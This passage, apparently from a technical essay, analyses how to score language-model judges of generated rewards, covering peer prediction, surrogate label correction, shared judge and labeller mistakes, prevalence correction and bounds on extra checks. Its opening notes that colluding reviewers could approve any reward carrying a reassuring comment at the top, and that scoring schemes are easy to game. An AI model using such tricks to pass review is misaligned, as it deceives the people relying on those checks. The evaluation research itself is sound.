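Liu and Chen's own scheme uses another participant's vote as the unreliable label and corrects for its errors. It can detect reviewers who always vote "match", because the estimated error rates then add up to 1, in which case it gives everyone a score of 0. It would not detect reviewers who all approve any reward that has a reassuring comment at the top. Their votes vary from reward to reward and always agree, so they look like perfect reviewers.

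Even without collusion, agreement with others is a poor measure of accuracy. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (Burrell and Schoenebeck, 2022) tested peer-prediction schemes on simulated peer grading and on real peer grades from four semesters. Most schemes measured the quality of a student's grading worse than simple baselines did, and the schemes that measured it best were easy to game. Adding a statistical model of how students grade made some schemes both better at measuring quality and harder to game.

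Peer prediction may be more useful for getting people to take care. Burrell and Schoenebeck describe a university course in which students graded more accurately when a peer-prediction scheme set their extra credit. Such a scheme could also help with hired reviewers of generated rewards. Training a language-model judge on such a score would probably teach it to predict other models' answers, whether or not those answers are right.

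### When the judge and the label share a mistake

The proof of the surrogate correction assumes that f and m are the same whatever probability the judge states. The label's errors must therefore be unrelated to the judge's errors among matches and, separately, among mismatches. Labels from a second language model often break this condition because models tend to make the same mistakes.

In a hypothetical set of 100 mismatched rewards, 10 are like Reward A and give full points for objects on the floor. The labels come from a model that takes "clear the table" to mean "leave nothing on the surface", so it passes those 10 and rejects the other 90. One judge shares this misreading and gives the 10 a 0.8 probability of matching the intent and the rest 0.2. Another judge gives all 100 a probability of 0.2. The labelling model still wrongly rejects 30% of matches.

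| Average over the 100 mismatches | Judge with the misreading | Judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| True Brier score | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Brier score against the labels | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Corrected score | −0.08 | 0.04 |

The wrong judge leads by 0.06 when scored against the labels, and the correction doubles its lead to 0.12. Better estimates of the error rates wouldn't help, because the label passes exactly 10% of the mismatches, as the formula assumes. The correction fails because the judge gets those same mismatches wrong. A true Brier score can't be negative, so a clearly negative average corrected score over a large set is a warning sign, but the average could easily stay positive in a set with many matches.

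Estimating the rates from agreement fails too. If the three reviewers are copies of one model and always vote alike, c₁, c₂ and c₃ are all 0.46. The equations then give error rates of exactly 0, so the correction changes nothing.

Researchers can test for shared mistakes if they have trusted labels for some of the rewards. They can calculate both the true score and the corrected score on those rewards, and if the two differ by more than chance would explain, the correction isn't safe to use for that judge. They can also choose labels whose errors are likely to differ from the judge's, such as labels from a program that runs the reward on outcomes a person picked. A hurried person may misread the code, but probably won't misread the request the way a language model would.

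### Correcting the share of approvals

Sometimes people only want to know what share of a set of rewards are matches. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate such shares from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts. They use the judge's sensitivity, which is 1 − f, and its specificity, which is 1 − m, in a formula that dates from 1978 and was first meant for screening tests:

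share of matches = (share approved − m) / (1 − f − m)

If a judge with f = 0.3 and m = 0.1 approves 46% of the rewards, the estimate is 0.36 / 0.6, or 60%. Setting S₁ to 1 and S₀ to 0 in the surrogate correction's two corrected scores, then averaging over the verdicts, gives the same formula.

Lee and colleagues add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in f and m as well as in the share approved. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot responses, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average error in the estimated win rates of all six chatbots. The 95% intervals contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

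The trusted labels may be more useful without the judge. Suppose researchers check 100 matches and 100 mismatches to estimate f and m, and the judge then rates an unlimited number of rewards. The estimate of 60% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the researchers instead checked 200 rewards at random and counted the matches, the standard error would be about 3.5 points.

Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, although the correction did better with GPT-4.1-mini on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. By their formula, the correction can do better for a judge with equal error rates only if the judge is wrong less than about 15% of the time.

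An advantage of this method is that it still works when the base rate changes, whereas several rival corrections become biased. But f and m have to stay the same, and they may not. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, had GPT-5.4-mini check whether formal statements mean the same as their sources. On competition problems, it wrongly rejected 5.3% of the faithful statements and missed 9.8% of the unfaithful ones. On undergraduate problems, it rejected 0.6% and missed 73.3%. (Each set of figures comes from only 25 problems.)

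If 60% of the undergraduate statements were faithful, this judge would approve about 89% of them. Correcting that figure with the judge's error rates on the competition problems would raise it to 93%, even further from the true 60%.

### Adding an imperfect check

Xu and colleagues use the same two error rates to determine whether an extra check makes a system's output better or worse. In their system, a language model translates an argument into formal language, and a proof assistant and several language-model judges check the translation. The model revises it until it passes every check or the attempts run out.

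An extra check can let more errors through, because it may reject a correct translation and send the system on to a later, wrong one that passes. Suppose the system returns a correct translation for a share c of problems and a wrong one that passed every check for a share w. The new check rejects a share f of those correct translations and passes a share m of the wrong ones. If the sequence of candidates stays the same, Xu and colleagues prove that

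mw ≤ new share of wrong translations ≤ w + cf

With c = 0.7, w = 0.1, f = 0.1 and m = 0.4, the new share lies between 0.04 and 0.17, so the check could reduce errors by 60% or increase them by 70%. Unlike the surrogate correction, these bounds don't require independent errors, because f and m are measured on outputs that the existing checks have already passed. However, they give only a range and can't be used to evaluate a judge's probabilities.

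In 25 human-labelled cases from a set of everyday reasoning problems, a check rejected 6 correct first-draft translations. Revision then introduced errors into 2 of those 6, though it also corrected 4 wrong drafts. A system that sends rejected rewards back for rewriting also risks introducing errors into correct ones.

Xu and colleagues also removed one check at a time. They had written down predictions for most of the effects beforehand, and none failed. Without the check on the meaning of each statement, the share of wrong translations that passed the remaining checks rose from 9.0% to 15.2% on the undergraduate problems and from 10.7% to 28.0% on the everyday ones. Removing a check also changes the feedback and therefore the candidates, so these results go beyond what the theorem covers.

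The labels are a bigger concern because, for most outputs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the translation and judged whether it was faithful. On the undergraduate problems, it missed 72% of the statements that humans had labelled unfaithful. If it tends to overlook its own misreadings, the true shares of wrong translations are higher than these figures.

A second judge may also fail to catch the errors that the first one misses. The judge that checks for missing claims passed 92% of the unfaithful outputs that the judge of meaning had missed, perhaps partly because it checks for a different kind of error.

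### Why a dispute is not an error

The corrections by Liu and Chen and by Lee and colleagues assume that each case has one right answer, as do the bounds by Xu and colleagues. Lee and colleagues say they treat human disagreement as absent or already resolved, and suggest that a distribution of judgements may be a better target where people really differ. Liu and Chen include subjective differences between reviewers in their error rates, so a difference of opinion counts as an error.

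If reviewers wrongly reject 30% of matches, reward B's 7 to 3 vote is exactly what to expect for a reward that is plainly a match. The average corrected score is then S₁, so a judge that states 1 gets a perfect 0 and a judge that states 0.7 gets 0.09. Against the votes themselves, the judge that states 0.7 scores better, with 0.21 against 0.30. The correction therefore gives the same result as scoring against the majority label. Collecting 1,000 votes with the same split would not change this, because the correction would still count all 300 objections as errors.

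Peer prediction doesn't need a right answer, and Ghosh and colleagues note that later variants were meant for opinions such as reviews. But it still penalises a vote that others don't share. In the scheme above, a diner paired with a cleaner who votes "match" receives a penalty of 0.49 for honestly voting "mismatch" and 0.12 for voting "match". Even if the scheme led everyone to vote honestly, the ten votes would still be split 7 to 3.

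The surrogate correction is still useful for labels on factual questions, such as whether Reward B's code gives points for a half-full cup in the bin.
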